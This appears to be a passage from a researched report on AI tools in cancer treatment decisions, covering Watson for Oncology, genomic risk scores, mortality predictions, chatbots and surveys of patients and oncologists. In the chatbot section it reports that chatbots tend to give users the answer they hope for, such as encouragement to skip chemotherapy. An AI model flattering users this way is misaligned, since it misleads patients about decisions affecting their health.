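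STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors train the system on bladder cancer. The doctors had very little evidence about how to treat patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but the task required them to assign a colour to each option, and they did. One of them, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that not every decision was backed by a randomised trial. An oncologist elsewhere who later saw a treatment in green could not tell from the colour whether it was based on a large trial or on the experience of a few New York specialists.

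Watson also displayed published studies beside its recommendations, but it found them in a separate search and did not base its advice on them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had. Kang noticed the mismatch because he treats breast cancer himself.

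### Agreement by cancer and country

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies that compared Watson's advice with doctors' decisions. Agreement ranged from 12% for stomach cancer to 96% for ovarian cancer, but both figures come from the same Chinese study and are based on only 42 and 24 patients respectively. Some of the larger studies in the review show that the agreement rate depends heavily on how agreement is defined.

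| Patients | Doctors' choice was "recommended" | Doctors' choice was "for consideration" | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 638 with breast cancer, India | 62% | 31% | 93% |
| 250 with colorectal cancer, China | 81% | 10% | 91% |
| 1,301 with breast cancer, China | 25% | 44% | 69% |
| 656 with colorectal cancer, South Korea | 49% | 17% | 66% |
| 102 with metastatic breast cancer, China | 18% | 10% | 28% |

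*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled seven studies with complete data, covering 1,738 patients. Doctors had chosen a treatment Watson recommended in 55% of cases and one it marked for consideration in another 29%. A hospital could therefore report the same results as 55% or 84% agreement, depending on whether it counted the second group.

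Many disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. In the study of metastatic breast cancer, 41% arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drugs not yet available in China. Another 43% arose because Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the doctors preferred a combination. The Indian doctors agreed with Watson much less often about women over 65 than about younger women. Doctors at a hospital in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases and decided against buying it. The director of the centre told STAT that Watson gave too much weight to American studies.

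Doctors' agreement with Watson could also fall sharply without any change in Watson's advice. Among South Korean patients with metastatic colorectal cancer, it fell from 64% to 20% after insurance began to cover newer drugs called biologics. Doctors switched to the biologics, while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. The earlier figure had therefore depended on what South Korean insurance covered.

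### Why agreement does not show that advice is correct

Counting how often Watson agrees with doctors treats the doctors' choice as the right answer. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. The team, which included IBM employees, paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that doctors at a Bangkok hospital had chosen. The two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs, and nobody examined those further. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

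| Panel's judgement of the 147 differing pairs | Number |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

A study that measured only agreement would have counted all 147 pairs against Watson, including the 19 in which the panel accepted its treatment and rejected the doctors'. It would also have missed any errors that the two shared. For one patient with rectal cancer, the panel rejected both treatments as out of date. If Watson and the doctors had picked the same outdated treatment, the researchers would have recorded the pair as identical without reviewing it further. Overall, the panel still found more of Watson's recommendations unacceptable, 75 to the doctors' 47. But it defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practice, so these counts cannot show which treatment would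 have helped a patient more.

A program can also reach high agreement with doctors when the decisions are easy. In the Chinese study of 1,301 women, the odds that Watson and the doctors agreed about adjuvant chemotherapy were about 14 times as high for stage III cancer as for stage I. If doctors give chemotherapy to 95 of every 100 women with stage III disease, a program that recommended it to all of them would agree with the doctors 95% of the time, but it would not help the 68-year-old with a two-point gain, whose decision is close.

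Several studies also compared survival. In a Chinese study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. This difference may reflect the patients' condition rather than the quality of the advice, because doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or the cancer is far advanced, and such patients die sooner whatever they are given. Wu and colleagues suspect this kind of distortion in a similar result for colorectal cancer, where advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival.

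Clinicians may agree with Watson because they rely on it. In an American study in the same review, clinicians with little experience of breast cancer chose treatments that matched Watson's 63% of the time on their own and 88% of the time once they could see its advice. Breast cancer specialists matched it 81% of the time in both cases. The most extreme case was UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to the manager of a Thai hospital's Watson programme, whose company owned most of UB Songdo. The hospital's agreement rate would have been just as high if the advice had been poor, though its patients may well have done better than they would have with a generalist's own choice.

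### Unsafe advice and the end of the product

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents about the system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, they were slide decks from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then a senior health executive at IBM. The company's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one example, a patient already bleeding severely for whom Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The Bangkok panel rejected one of Watson's lung cancer plans partly because the drug bevacizumab would put the patient at risk of bleeding.

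STAT reporters Ross and Swetlitz later wrote in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer* that the documents showed IBM had trained the system on hypothetical patients, although its executives had publicly said otherwise. This may help to explain the bleeding example, since a doctor who invents a lung cancer patient to train a program includes the complications that come to mind, but real patients have others.

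Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. IBM responded that it had issued 11 software updates in the previous year, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the treating doctor always makes the final decision. The documents are good evidence that Watson gave dangerous advice and that people at IBM knew. They don't show how often this happened, because they list examples without showing how many recommendations were checked to find them. The absence of known harm is weak reassurance, because a cancer patient who dies after poor treatment looks much like one who dies after good treatment.

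Few hospitals came to depend on the product. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told IBM that the hospital "bought it for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology in 2020, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, which cites the New York Times. Advisory Board (2021), summarising the same newspaper article, names only a sister product, Watson for Genomics, as discontinued. IBM then sold its health division's assets to a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion (AuntMinnie, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

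### Genomic scores in the clinic

Watson's advice on adjuvant chemotherapy depended heavily on whether it had a genomic test result. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, studied this in South Korean women with early breast cancer. The percentages in Wu and colleagues' review imply that 25 of the 95 women had chemotherapy and 70 did not. Without the test result, Watson recommended chemotherapy for 23 of the 25 and also for 55 of the 70. With it, Watson recommended chemotherapy for about a fifth of the women whose doctors had left it out, so much of the disagreement seems to have come from the missing test.

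Doctors also change their minds after seeing a score. *Understanding Biomarkers in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer* cites two studies, both from before the main results of TAILORx, in which Oncotype DX changed 44% and 31.5% of treatment decisions. *Implications of the 21-gene recurrence score assay (Oncotype DX)*, a study from Kuwait's national cancer centre, found a similar rate, with changed recommendations for 37 of 100 patients. After seeing the score, doctors dropped chemotherapy for 29 of the 46 patients (63%) they had first recommended it for, and recommended it for eight of the other 54.

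Comparing a doctor's plan before and after the score is a good way to measure the score's influence, but it can't show that the new plan was better. The doctor has to consult the trials for that.

TAILORx gave oncologists a reason to leave out chemotherapy for most women with scores from 11 to 25, but chemotherapy use was already falling years before the trial reported on those scores in 2018. Allison Kurian and colleagues found that among women in Georgia and Los Angeles with early hormone-sensitive breast cancer, chemotherapy use fell from 34.5% in 2013 to 21.3% in 2015. Any fall after 2018 would therefore be hard to attribute to the trial alone.

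The trial also changed what counts as a departure from the score. Under the older cut-offs, a score of 22 fell in a middle band with no clear recommendation, so an oncologist could hardly depart from it. Since 2018, giving chemotherapy at that score has gone against the evidence for older women but not for younger ones, so a hospital that counts departures without looking at age will get the number wrong.

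Even in TAILORx, where a protocol set the treatment, some women assigned to chemotherapy did not have it. Outside trials, doctors and patients have more reasons to choose differently. *How to Tackle Discordance in Adjuvant Chemotherapy Recommendations* lists the tumour's stage and microscopic features and the patient's fitness, other illnesses and preference, and notes that there is no gold standard for the decision. Fear of recurrence can also lead a patient to choose the more intensive treatment.

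These reasons matter when someone tries to judge reliance from medical records. Three women with a score of 30 might go without chemotherapy for different reasons. One has a weak heart, one understood the likely gain and thought it too small, and one has an oncologist who distrusts genomic tests. A cancer registry would record all three in the same way, though only the third case shows under-reliance. The cases could be told apart only if each oncologist wrote down at the time why she departed from the score.

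### Predictions of death at the University of Pennsylvania

Oncologists tend to overestimate how long their patients will live. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, this leads to overly aggressive treatment and delays end-of-life planning. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built a model that used health records to predict which cancer patients were likely to die within six months. Its predictions served only to prompt oncologists to ask patients what they wanted from the time they had left, not to recommend treatments.

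Christopher Manz, Ravi Parikh and colleagues tested the prompts in a randomised trial that began in 2019, and published the longer-term results in *JAMA Oncology* in 2023. All the clinics began with usual care, then switched to the prompts at randomly assigned times. After the switch, clinicians received a weekly email that listed the high-risk patients they were about to see and compared their own record of such conversations with that of their colleagues. They also received a text message on the day of the appointment.

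The share of high-risk patients' visits that had a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The researchers found no effect on hospice use or deaths in hospital.

The clinics switched at randomly chosen times, so this is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of records. It still does not show what the model contributed, because the emails also told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and that might have led to more conversations even if a nurse had picked the patients. A fall in drug use is good only if the patients who went without had said they did not want more treatment, and the measured fall would also include any patients who would have wanted one more course.

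The clinicians relied only partly on the model. Even with the prompts, more than 86% of visits by high-risk patients had no recorded conversation. Some of those patients may already have had the conversation, and clinicians may sometimes have thought the prediction was wrong or the timing was bad.

Using the algorithm this way makes its mistakes less harmful. If it wrongly flags a patient who has years to live, she may have an upsetting conversation earlier than she needed to, but no drug has been given or withheld. That protection would disappear if oncologists treated the flag as conclusive. In interviews with 29 clinicians in the same health system, one doctor expected the predictions to serve as a reminder, since doctors can fool themselves into thinking a patient is doing well. Others worried that clinicians would rely on the predictions more than on their own intuition.

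### Chatbots

Michael Foote, an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told Katie Couric Media that it is very common for patients to look up their condition with a chatbot. He finds that those who do often ask better questions. His impression covers only patients who mention using a chatbot, so it would miss anyone who declined treatment after talking to one and never came to the clinic.

The best-known error rate is for ChatGPT-3.5, which is now outdated. In a study published in *JAMA Oncology* in 2023, Shan Chen, Foote and colleagues asked it 104 questions about how to treat various cancers. About a third of the answers that recommended treatment included at least one treatment that did not match American guidelines. Katie Couric Media describes these answers as ones that "turned out to be wrong", but each also included at least one treatment that did match. This may be worse for a patient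 than an answer that is wrong throughout, because the correct part makes the rest more believable. James Janopaul-Naylor, a radiation oncologist at Chen's hospital, fears that patients will seize on the misleading parts if these confirm what they already think.

Both doctors say that chatbots have improved a great deal since then. Newer studies mostly compare them with tumour boards, meetings where hospital specialists agree on a patient's treatment. In Wu and colleagues' review, agreement ranged from 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on ten breast cancer cases to 93% in a study that tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 171 men with prostate cancer. In one small study of head and neck cancer patients, agreement was 84% for GPT-4o and 92% for Llama 3. All these models are now old, and a current one would probably do better.

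Differences between models explain only part of this wide range. In two German studies of 20 breast cancer cases each, ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the specialists was 35–50% in one and 83% in the other. The same model can thus appear mediocre or good depending on the cases, the wording of the question and how researchers score the answer. As in the Watson studies, a weakness of these figures is that researchers treated the specialists' decision as correct.

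Comparisons with tumour boards are even less informative about patients at home, because researchers usually type in the findings that the specialists had, while a patient types what she remembers and thinks relevant. One of Janopaul-Naylor's patients became alarmed about his prostate cancer because he had entered a blood test result wrongly. If a patient leaves out her age, the chatbot cannot allow for it, though a 35-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same diagnosis may need different treatment. Chatbots also tend to give the answer the user hopes for, so a woman who mentions that she dreads chemotherapy may get a more encouraging answer about skipping it than one who does not.

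An answer can also be out of date. A chatbot whose training ended before the OPTIMA results appeared in 2026, and which does not search the web, could still tell a patient with a low Prosigna score that no large randomised trial has tested the score.

Janopaul-Naylor suggests asking the same question in different ways or asking more than one chatbot, because conflicting answers are less likely to be right. Conflict is a sensible warning sign, but agreement is a less reliable sign that an answer is right, because companies train their chatbots on much of the same text and several may repeat the same error.

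### One patient's own tool

Steve Brown was 60 when emergency doctors found an aggressive blood cancer related to multiple myeloma. His own doctors had attributed his symptoms to mild gastritis or stress. MDLinx's *The patient-built AI that changed a myeloma treatment plan* (2026) summarises his account, first published in STAT. After the diagnosis, Brown gave his medical records to "Haley", an AI tool he had built on language models from four companies. It picked out mild anaemia, raised ferritin and low antibody levels, a pattern that can point to bone marrow disease. He then used it to study his cancer's genetic changes and look for treatments that might suit them. After consulting several specialists, he began taking daratumumab with venetoclax instead of the standard treatment. The combination has not been through full clinical trials.

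Brown's case shows that a patient with unusual technical skill can use such a tool to raise options that his doctors take seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the tool would have found the cancer sooner, because Brown already knew the diagnosis when he ran it, and a pattern is easier to recognise as important in hindsight. Many people with mild anaemia and raised ferritin do not have myeloma. To find out how useful the warning is, researchers would have to run the tool on the earlier records of people who later developed myeloma and of people who did not, and count both the correct warnings and the false alarms.

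The case also cannot show how often tools like this improve treatment, because that would require knowing how many patients used them. If 1,000 patients used such tools to question their treatment, and 20 ended up with a better plan and 60 with a worse one, readers might see only one published account. It would probably come from one of the 20, because people who are well and pleased are more likely to write about it. Brown also has a business reason to tell his story, since he heads CureWise, the company that offers an app based on his tool. It is uncertain whether even Brown benefited, because nobody can know how he would have done on the standard drugs.

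### What users knew about the testing

IBM had not run a clinical trial of Watson by 2017, so doctors who consulted it then could not look up whether it helped patients. The existing studies had appeared only as conference abstracts, and all but one came from paying customers or had IBM staff among their authors. Some users also misunderstood where the advice came from. A cancer specialist at Jupiter Medical Center told patients that it was "a worldwide consultation", but it came from a small group of doctors in New York.

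Norden dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a trial before selling the product, saying that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because anyone can see whether a parachute has worked. His slides from that summer recorded the complaints about unsafe advice, so IBM knew more about the system's errors than any single customer did. The generalists in Mongolia followed the system's advice most closely and were the least able to find errors in it.

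An oncologist who uses Oncotype DX can read who took part in the TAILORx trial, how large a benefit from chemotherapy the trial could have missed, and why that benefit may differ for women under 50. Patients usually know only what their oncologist tells them.

The Pennsylvania clinicians had doubts about the accuracy of machine predictions. Unlike a simple risk score, the model also did not show them which facts its predictions were based on. These problems mattered less for the way they used the model, because a clinician who knows the patient can judge whether it is time to talk about her wishes even if the predicted risk is not exactly right.

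People who ask a chatbot about treatment have the least evidence for judging its accuracy. A patient who looks for an error rate will probably find one for a model that the company has since replaced, measured on questions that doctors wrote. Foote advises patients to ask for references and check that they exist and are reliable, but this tests only one answer and gives little evidence about the next. Brown knew which models his tool used and which records he had given it, but he had no test of how often it was right. He took its suggestions to oncologists before acting on them.

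## Surveys, interviews and citizens' juries

Steve Brown showed his tool's suggestions to oncologists before he acted on them, and most cancer patients in surveys and interviews say they would do much the same. Most oncologists say they must be able to explain an algorithm before they use it. These answers are good evidence of what people want, but they depend on who took part and how researchers worded the questions. Many respondents had also never faced the choice they were describing.

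### What oncologists say they need

Between November 2022 and July 2023, Andrew Hantel, Gregory Abel and colleagues surveyed American oncologists about the ethics of AI in cancer care. They sent 387 surveys, received 204 completed ones, and published the results in *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| View | Share of the 204 oncologists |
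|---|---|
| Oncologists must be able to explain a model before clinics use it | 84.8% |
| Patients must be able to explain it too | 23.0% |
| Patients should consent to its use in treatment decisions | 81.4% |
| Developers are responsible for medico-legal problems with AI | 90.7% |
| Physicians share that responsibility | 47.1% |
| Hospitals share that responsibility | 43.1% |
| Oncologists should protect patients from biased tools | 76.5% |
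| Confident of recognising a model that represents patients poorly | 27.9% |

Explaining a model meant being able to say how it reached a result, which people could judge by different standards. An oncologist can tell a patient that Oncotype DX measures the activity of 21 genes and that a higher score means a higher risk of recurrence, but may not know how much weight the test gives each gene. Probably only some of the 84.8% would accept this account as an explanation.

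At least 119 of the 204 wanted patients to consent to the use of a model but did not think patients needed to be able to explain it. These views are compatible, since people consent to anaesthetics without being able to explain how they work. But consent means little unless the patient learns something that could change her mind, for example that nobody has tested the model on women her age.

At least 99 of the oncologists thought their profession should protect patients from biased tools but were not confident that they could recognise a model that represents patients poorly. Explanations of single results would not help them much, because a list of the features that raised a woman's estimated risk does not show whether the training data included women like her. The oncologists would therefore need to be told how accurate the model is.

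The survey began in the month that ChatGPT came out. When the results appeared in 2024, AI in cancer care was still used mainly to find tumours on slides and scans, according to Dana-Farber's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications*. Most respondents had therefore probably never used the treatment models they were giving opinions about.

### When the oncologist and the model disagree

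Hantel and colleagues also asked oncologists what they would do if a model selected a different treatment from the one they planned to recommend. The most common response, from 75 oncologists (36.8%), was to present both options and let the patient decide. Oncologists in academic practice had 2.56 times the odds of other oncologists of choosing this response, with a plausible range of 1.19 to 5.51. That would fit about half of the academic oncologists and three in ten of the others choosing it.

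Telling a patient that her oncologist and the model disagree respects her, since she will live with the result and may want another opinion. Whether to leave the decision to her depends on what they disagree about. If both predict the same gain in survival but one gives more weight to side effects, she is the best person to decide. If they predict different gains, her oncologist knows more than she does about which is right.

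Suppose the 68-year-old's oncologist thinks her risk of dying of the cancer without chemotherapy is 10%, twice the algorithm's estimate. Chemotherapy would then lower that risk by four percentage points instead of two. As before, the chance of permanent nerve damage is 10%, and *w* is how bad she thinks that damage would be, on a scale where 1 is as bad as dying within ten years.

| *w* | Best choice if the algorithm is right | Best choice if the oncologist is right |
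|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Chemotherapy | Chemotherapy |
| 0.3 | No chemotherapy | Chemotherapy |
| 0.5 | No chemotherapy | No chemotherapy |

At 0.1 or 0.5, the disagreement doesn't affect what the patient should do, and her oncologist can find this out by asking how she feels about nerve damage. At 0.3, the decision depends on whose estimate is better. The oncologist can check the data that went into the algorithm, look up how well it performed in women of 68, or ask a colleague. If she only presents the two estimates, the patient has to guess which is better.

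Some oncologists may leave the choice to the patient partly to avoid blame. Nine in ten respondents held developers responsible for medico-legal problems, but fewer than half thought physicians shared the responsibility. It is unclear from these percentages how many had this motive, and others may have thought that patients should make any choice between two reasonable treatments.

### Patients who want a doctor in charge

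Patients ask for a doctor's involvement more often than for an explanation of the algorithm. Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, report an online survey of 475 people in the UK, 85% of whom had cancer or had had it. Asked what would make AI more acceptable in their care, 84% chose an assurance that health professionals would stay involved, and 61% chose a clear explanation of how the AI works. People could choose both, so nobody had to say which they would give up. About a third of those who described a concern in their own words also asked for a human to stay in control, so the list of options doesn't fully explain the 84%.

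Only 3% of respondents completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions, but a sensible patient might not completely trust an oncologist to do that either. The question also covered AI in general, including both validated survival calculators and chatbots. The 36% who were unsure about AI assistance in their treatment or unwilling to accept it include both people whom an oncologist might quickly reassure and people who would refuse whatever the oncologist said.

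Comfort with AI-assisted diagnosis rose from 32% among people who reported no understanding of AI in cancer care to 93% among those who reported a good one. Colliver and colleagues conclude that oncologists should learn enough about AI to explain it to their patients. But respondents rated their own understanding, so the difference may partly reflect people who already like AI reading more about it or thinking they know more. Older respondents were the most willing to accept AI-assisted diagnosis and the least likely to report a good understanding, so people evidently accept AI for other reasons too. Greater acceptance is also the wrong goal if patients accept results that may not apply to them, such as a low Prosigna score for a woman under 40.

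Involving a doctor protects patients only if she can detect the algorithm's mistakes. Colliver and colleagues describe a design that might help, in which the software first estimates familiar facts, such as the tumour's stage and grade, and then bases its recommendation on them. If it rated a tumour as grade 1 and the pathologist had found grade 2, the oncologist could correct the grade and see the recommendation change. The design is only a concept. An oncologist using it could easily spot a wrong grade, but she might not notice if the software gave grade too much weight.

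Few patients in these studies had any experience of a medical algorithm. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) reports 2024 interviews with 18 Norwegian men who did. A tool called PROVIZ had analysed their MRI scans as part of their diagnosis. They accepted it mainly because they trusted the health service and because their doctors explained, justified and endorsed it. One trusted the hospital staff partly because of good experiences with hernia, knee and shoulder surgery elsewhere. The men wanted a person to check the tool's results, and they forgave human errors more readily than errors by AI.

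A successful hernia operation is not evidence that software can read an MRI scan. Relying on a doctor's endorsement is more reasonable, if the doctor has looked into the tool. But fewer than three in ten of the American oncologists felt confident that they could recognise a model that represents patients poorly. If Norwegian specialists are no more confident, the men were relying on a check that few of their doctors could make. The interviews probably also exaggerate the effect of endorsement, because every participant had already agreed to the use of AI. All of them had low-risk cancer, and the interviewers worked for the university that developed PROVIZ.

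Cancer patients had asked for the same arrangement years earlier, while IBM was still selling Watson for Oncology. Researchers held nine focus groups with 46 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital whose doctors had trained the system. According to a registry entry copied by Syfrah, the study was limited to English-speaking patients of the hospital who lived in the New York area. The patients welcomed Watson as a supplement to their doctors' judgement but worried about incomplete data and about doctors relying on it too much. They had good reason to worry, since IBM's internal documents later revealed that Watson had given unsafe advice, but their general approval of the idea was not evidence that the system worked well.

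Patient satisfaction is equally poor evidence of a system's quality, because a patient might be just as pleased with a clear explanation of the wrong treatment. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams*, surveyed cancer patients at a South Korean hospital. Among those whose specialists had used Watson, 86.8% came to see the hospital more favourably after treatment, compared with 71.2% of those whose specialists had not. The Watson group also rated their explanations slightly easier to understand (9.53 against 9.24).

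### Advice to treat, to wait or to prepare

Patients may respond differently to an algorithm that recommends treatment and one that recommends no treatment. Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, put both cases to 110 men with prostate cancer in November and December 2025. The men were on active surveillance, with regular tests and no treatment unless the cancer progressed. The researchers asked them to imagine that a doctor had confirmed either treatment or continued surveillance would be suitable, and an AI then recommended one.

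Three men would fully accept a recommendation to continue surveillance without further checks, but none would do so for a recommendation to start treatment. Very few rejected either recommendation outright. Most said they would consider the advice and then consult a doctor or do more research. Chai and colleagues suggest that the men were more careful about treatment because it carries more risk. This is plausible, but three men are too few to establish a difference. If each of the three had been equally likely to favour either kind of advice, there would still be a one in four chance that all three favoured the same kind.

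The men had also already chosen surveillance, so the advice to continue agreed with their decision. A woman who dreads recurrence and expected to have chemotherapy is in a different position if a low genomic score leads to advice against it. The men came mostly from the readers of a newsletter about active surveillance, and only about 5.5% of its subscribers responded, so they may have been unusually committed to avoiding treatment. A survey of men who had chosen surgery might have found the opposite pattern.

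When asked what would increase their trust in AI, 55.5% of the men chose proof that it was more accurate than doctors, while 31.8% chose proof that it was equally accurate. But an algorithm that is no more accurate than a doctor can still improve her decisions if it is right about some patients she would get wrong and she can tell when to follow it.

An algorithm can also help a patient prepare for a treatment she has already chosen. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of the Clinical Utility of Predictive Risk Models* (Miller, McCann and colleagues, 2024) describes what 28 patients and 26 clinicians in five European countries said in early 2019 about models that would predict a person's symptoms during chemotherapy. Many patients liked the idea for practical reasons, such as being able to buy creams in advance or arrange sick leave. A single mother could have organised more help at home.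 One patient had feared nausea most and thought that a low predicted risk would have spared her "a lot of dreading".

Others doubted that such predictions were possible, or feared that expecting a symptom might bring it on. Both patients and clinicians were uneasy because they did not know how a model would produce its predictions. But a mistaken symptom prediction would usually do less harm than a mistaken decision about chemotherapy. A woman loses little by buying a cream she never needs, though she may be badly unprepared for nausea if she was told not to expect it.

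Some patients could use the same kind of prediction before choosing treatment. The 68-year-old needs an estimate of her own risk of permanent nerve damage, which the example above assumed was 10%. She would then have to hold the model to a higher standard, because an error could lead her to refuse drugs she would otherwise have accepted.

### Where the data came from and how the model computes

When people ask how an algorithm works, they may mean where its data came from or how it turns those data into a result. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2023) calls the first "source" explainability and the second "functional" explainability. Its analysis covers interviews held in 2021 with 18 patients, 14 physicians and six nurse coordinators about a planned calculator that would predict survival after surgery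 to implant a pump in patients with advanced heart failure.

Patients and physicians cared most about whether the estimates were accurate and whether the data came from relevant patients. One physician cared little about how the calculator derived its results, saying that "if it works well then it works well". A patient was inclined to trust numbers that were "actual results of what somebody went through".

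The distinction between source and functional information is useful for genomic scores such as Prosigna. Source information includes who took part in the OPTIMA trial, how many affected lymph nodes they had and whether premenopausal women also had ovarian suppression. Functional information includes how the test combines the activity of its 50 genes. A 45-year-old with a low score can use the source information, but not the formula, to check whether she resembles the women in the trial and would have the same hormone treatment.

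Some physicians distrusted models based only on patients who had received the pump, and wanted data on people who had declined it or had not been candidates. The data behind PhenopyCell, the lung cancer model, had a similar gap. Physicians also expected a model trained on patients with outdated pumps to perform worse for people with newer ones. An explanation of the computation could easily leave out this problem too.

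Besides source information, many patients and physicians wanted to know which facts about a person most influenced the estimate. Physicians thought this especially important when the estimate differed from their own judgement. Despite agreement that accuracy was important, some physicians would accept about 70% while others wanted 90% or more. They often discussed accuracy using statistics such as the AUC, which can be high even when risk estimates are poorly calibrated.

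Kostick-Quenet and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the assumption that patients will blindly trust a tool their clinical team endorses. The Norwegian men gave much more weight to endorsement. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since the heart-pump interviewers asked directly about accuracy and relevance. The heart patients were also discussing a calculator that did not yet exist, and 17 of the 18 already had the pump, while the Norwegian men had recently been through a diagnosis that involved AI. The two findings are compatible, because a patient can care most about accuracy and still have no way to judge it except by asking a doctor.

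### Two citizens' juries

Surveys often collect quick answers from people who have thought little about a subject. A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public for several days to hear evidence, argue about it and reach a decision. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues convened two such juries in England, each with 18 members, to find out how people weigh accuracy against explanation, and reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The first jury met in Coventry in February 2019 and the second in Manchester the following week. According to Participedia, which documents such projects, the organisers recruited jurors through radio, newspaper and job advertisements.

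The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries, describes how the week was organised. Jurors first learned about AI and the relevant law, including what explanations the law requires. One expert then argued for putting performance first and another for putting explanation first, and the jurors listed reasons for each position. On the third and fourth days they considered uses of AI in stroke diagnosis, kidney transplantation, job recruitment and criminal justice. For each, they read a scenario, watched a video of someone who worked in the field and heard a presentation. They voted for one of three systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions.

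Both juries strongly favoured accuracy over explanation in the two healthcare scenarios, according to HeRC, a health data research centre in Manchester. The results differed for recruitment and criminal justice. One juror thought an explanation inessential "where it is a matter of life or death". The jurors considered AI's speed essential for diagnosing a stroke but not for kidney transplants, so urgency alone can't explain why they put accuracy first in both.

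Agreement between the two juries makes the result more convincing. But jurors influence one another as they deliberate, so the 36 votes are weaker evidence than 36 separate opinions would be. The choice was also simpler than the one a patient faces, because the scenarios fixed how accurate each system was. A patient has to decide whether to believe the accuracy figure, and she may want an explanation because she doubts it. If she shares the jurors' priorities, she first needs evidence that the algorithm is accurate for people like her.

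A stroke diagnosis is also either right or wrong, but even a perfect prediction of the 68-year-old's survival would not settle whether she should have chemotherapy. She could agree with the jurors about the prediction and still want reasons for a recommendation to have the treatment.

A larger group of people gave similar answers in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In one of its studies, participants read that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, then used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for several uses of AI. Spiegelhalter's Titanic example showed that people do not always have to choose between the two. It is useful to know what they would give up when they must, but this does not mean they would be content without an explanation they could have had with no loss of accuracy.

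Focus groups in Denmark helped researchers decide what to ask in a national survey, *Population preferences for performance and explainability*. Participants' views also depended on who was responsible for the final decision and whether the AI might discriminate. Someone could therefore vote for the most accurate system in a jury but reject it in a hospital where no doctor takes responsibility for its advice.

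### What researchers have not asked about chatbots

A 42-year-old woman learned from a chatbot that she had breast cancer. She had uploaded her biopsy report because she could not understand the medical terms, and she made an appointment with her doctor afterwards. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewed her and 19 other patients at a clinic in Türkiye in July 2026. All 20 had been diagnosed within the past six months and had used a chatbot since. The researchers screened only 27 patients to find these 20, so chatbot use was common at this clinic.

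Patients used chatbots to interpret test results, prepare for appointments and find out whether a symptom was an expected side effect. They often did so while waiting for a doctor to explain a result, and the answers gave them at most temporary relief until then. They said they compared the answers with what their doctors told them. Some hid their chatbot use from their doctors because they feared judgement, so a doctor could correct a wrong answer only if the patient happened to raise the same point.

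The interviewer was an oncologist who treated some of the participants. Alemdar and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have been reluctant to criticise doctors or admit how they used chatbots. They had people not involved in the patients' care analyse the transcripts, but this could not recover what patients had withheld in the interviews.

Researchers have asked patients little about tools like these. Flinders University's *People affected by cancer need a stronger voice in shaping Generative AI* (2026) describes a review of studies on how patients, survivors and carers regard generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The review found 32 studies among 2,441 records. Most concerned cancer information or simplified medical reports. Three covered accountability, and none covered people's views on safety, transparency, equity or keeping humans in control of decisions.

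Patients do have views on these subjects. In *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held 15 focus groups on medical AI more broadly, and participants raised safety as one of their concerns. The gap in the later studies therefore reflects what researchers chose to ask. For example, those 32 studies don't show whether patients want a chatbot to refuse questions about skipping chemotherapy, or whom they would blame if it gave a dangerous answer.

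According to the review, people's trust in generative AI often depended on whether the answers seemed accurate, personal and emotionally appropriate. Patients can judge whether an answer is personal and emotionally appropriate, but neither quality shows that it is correct.

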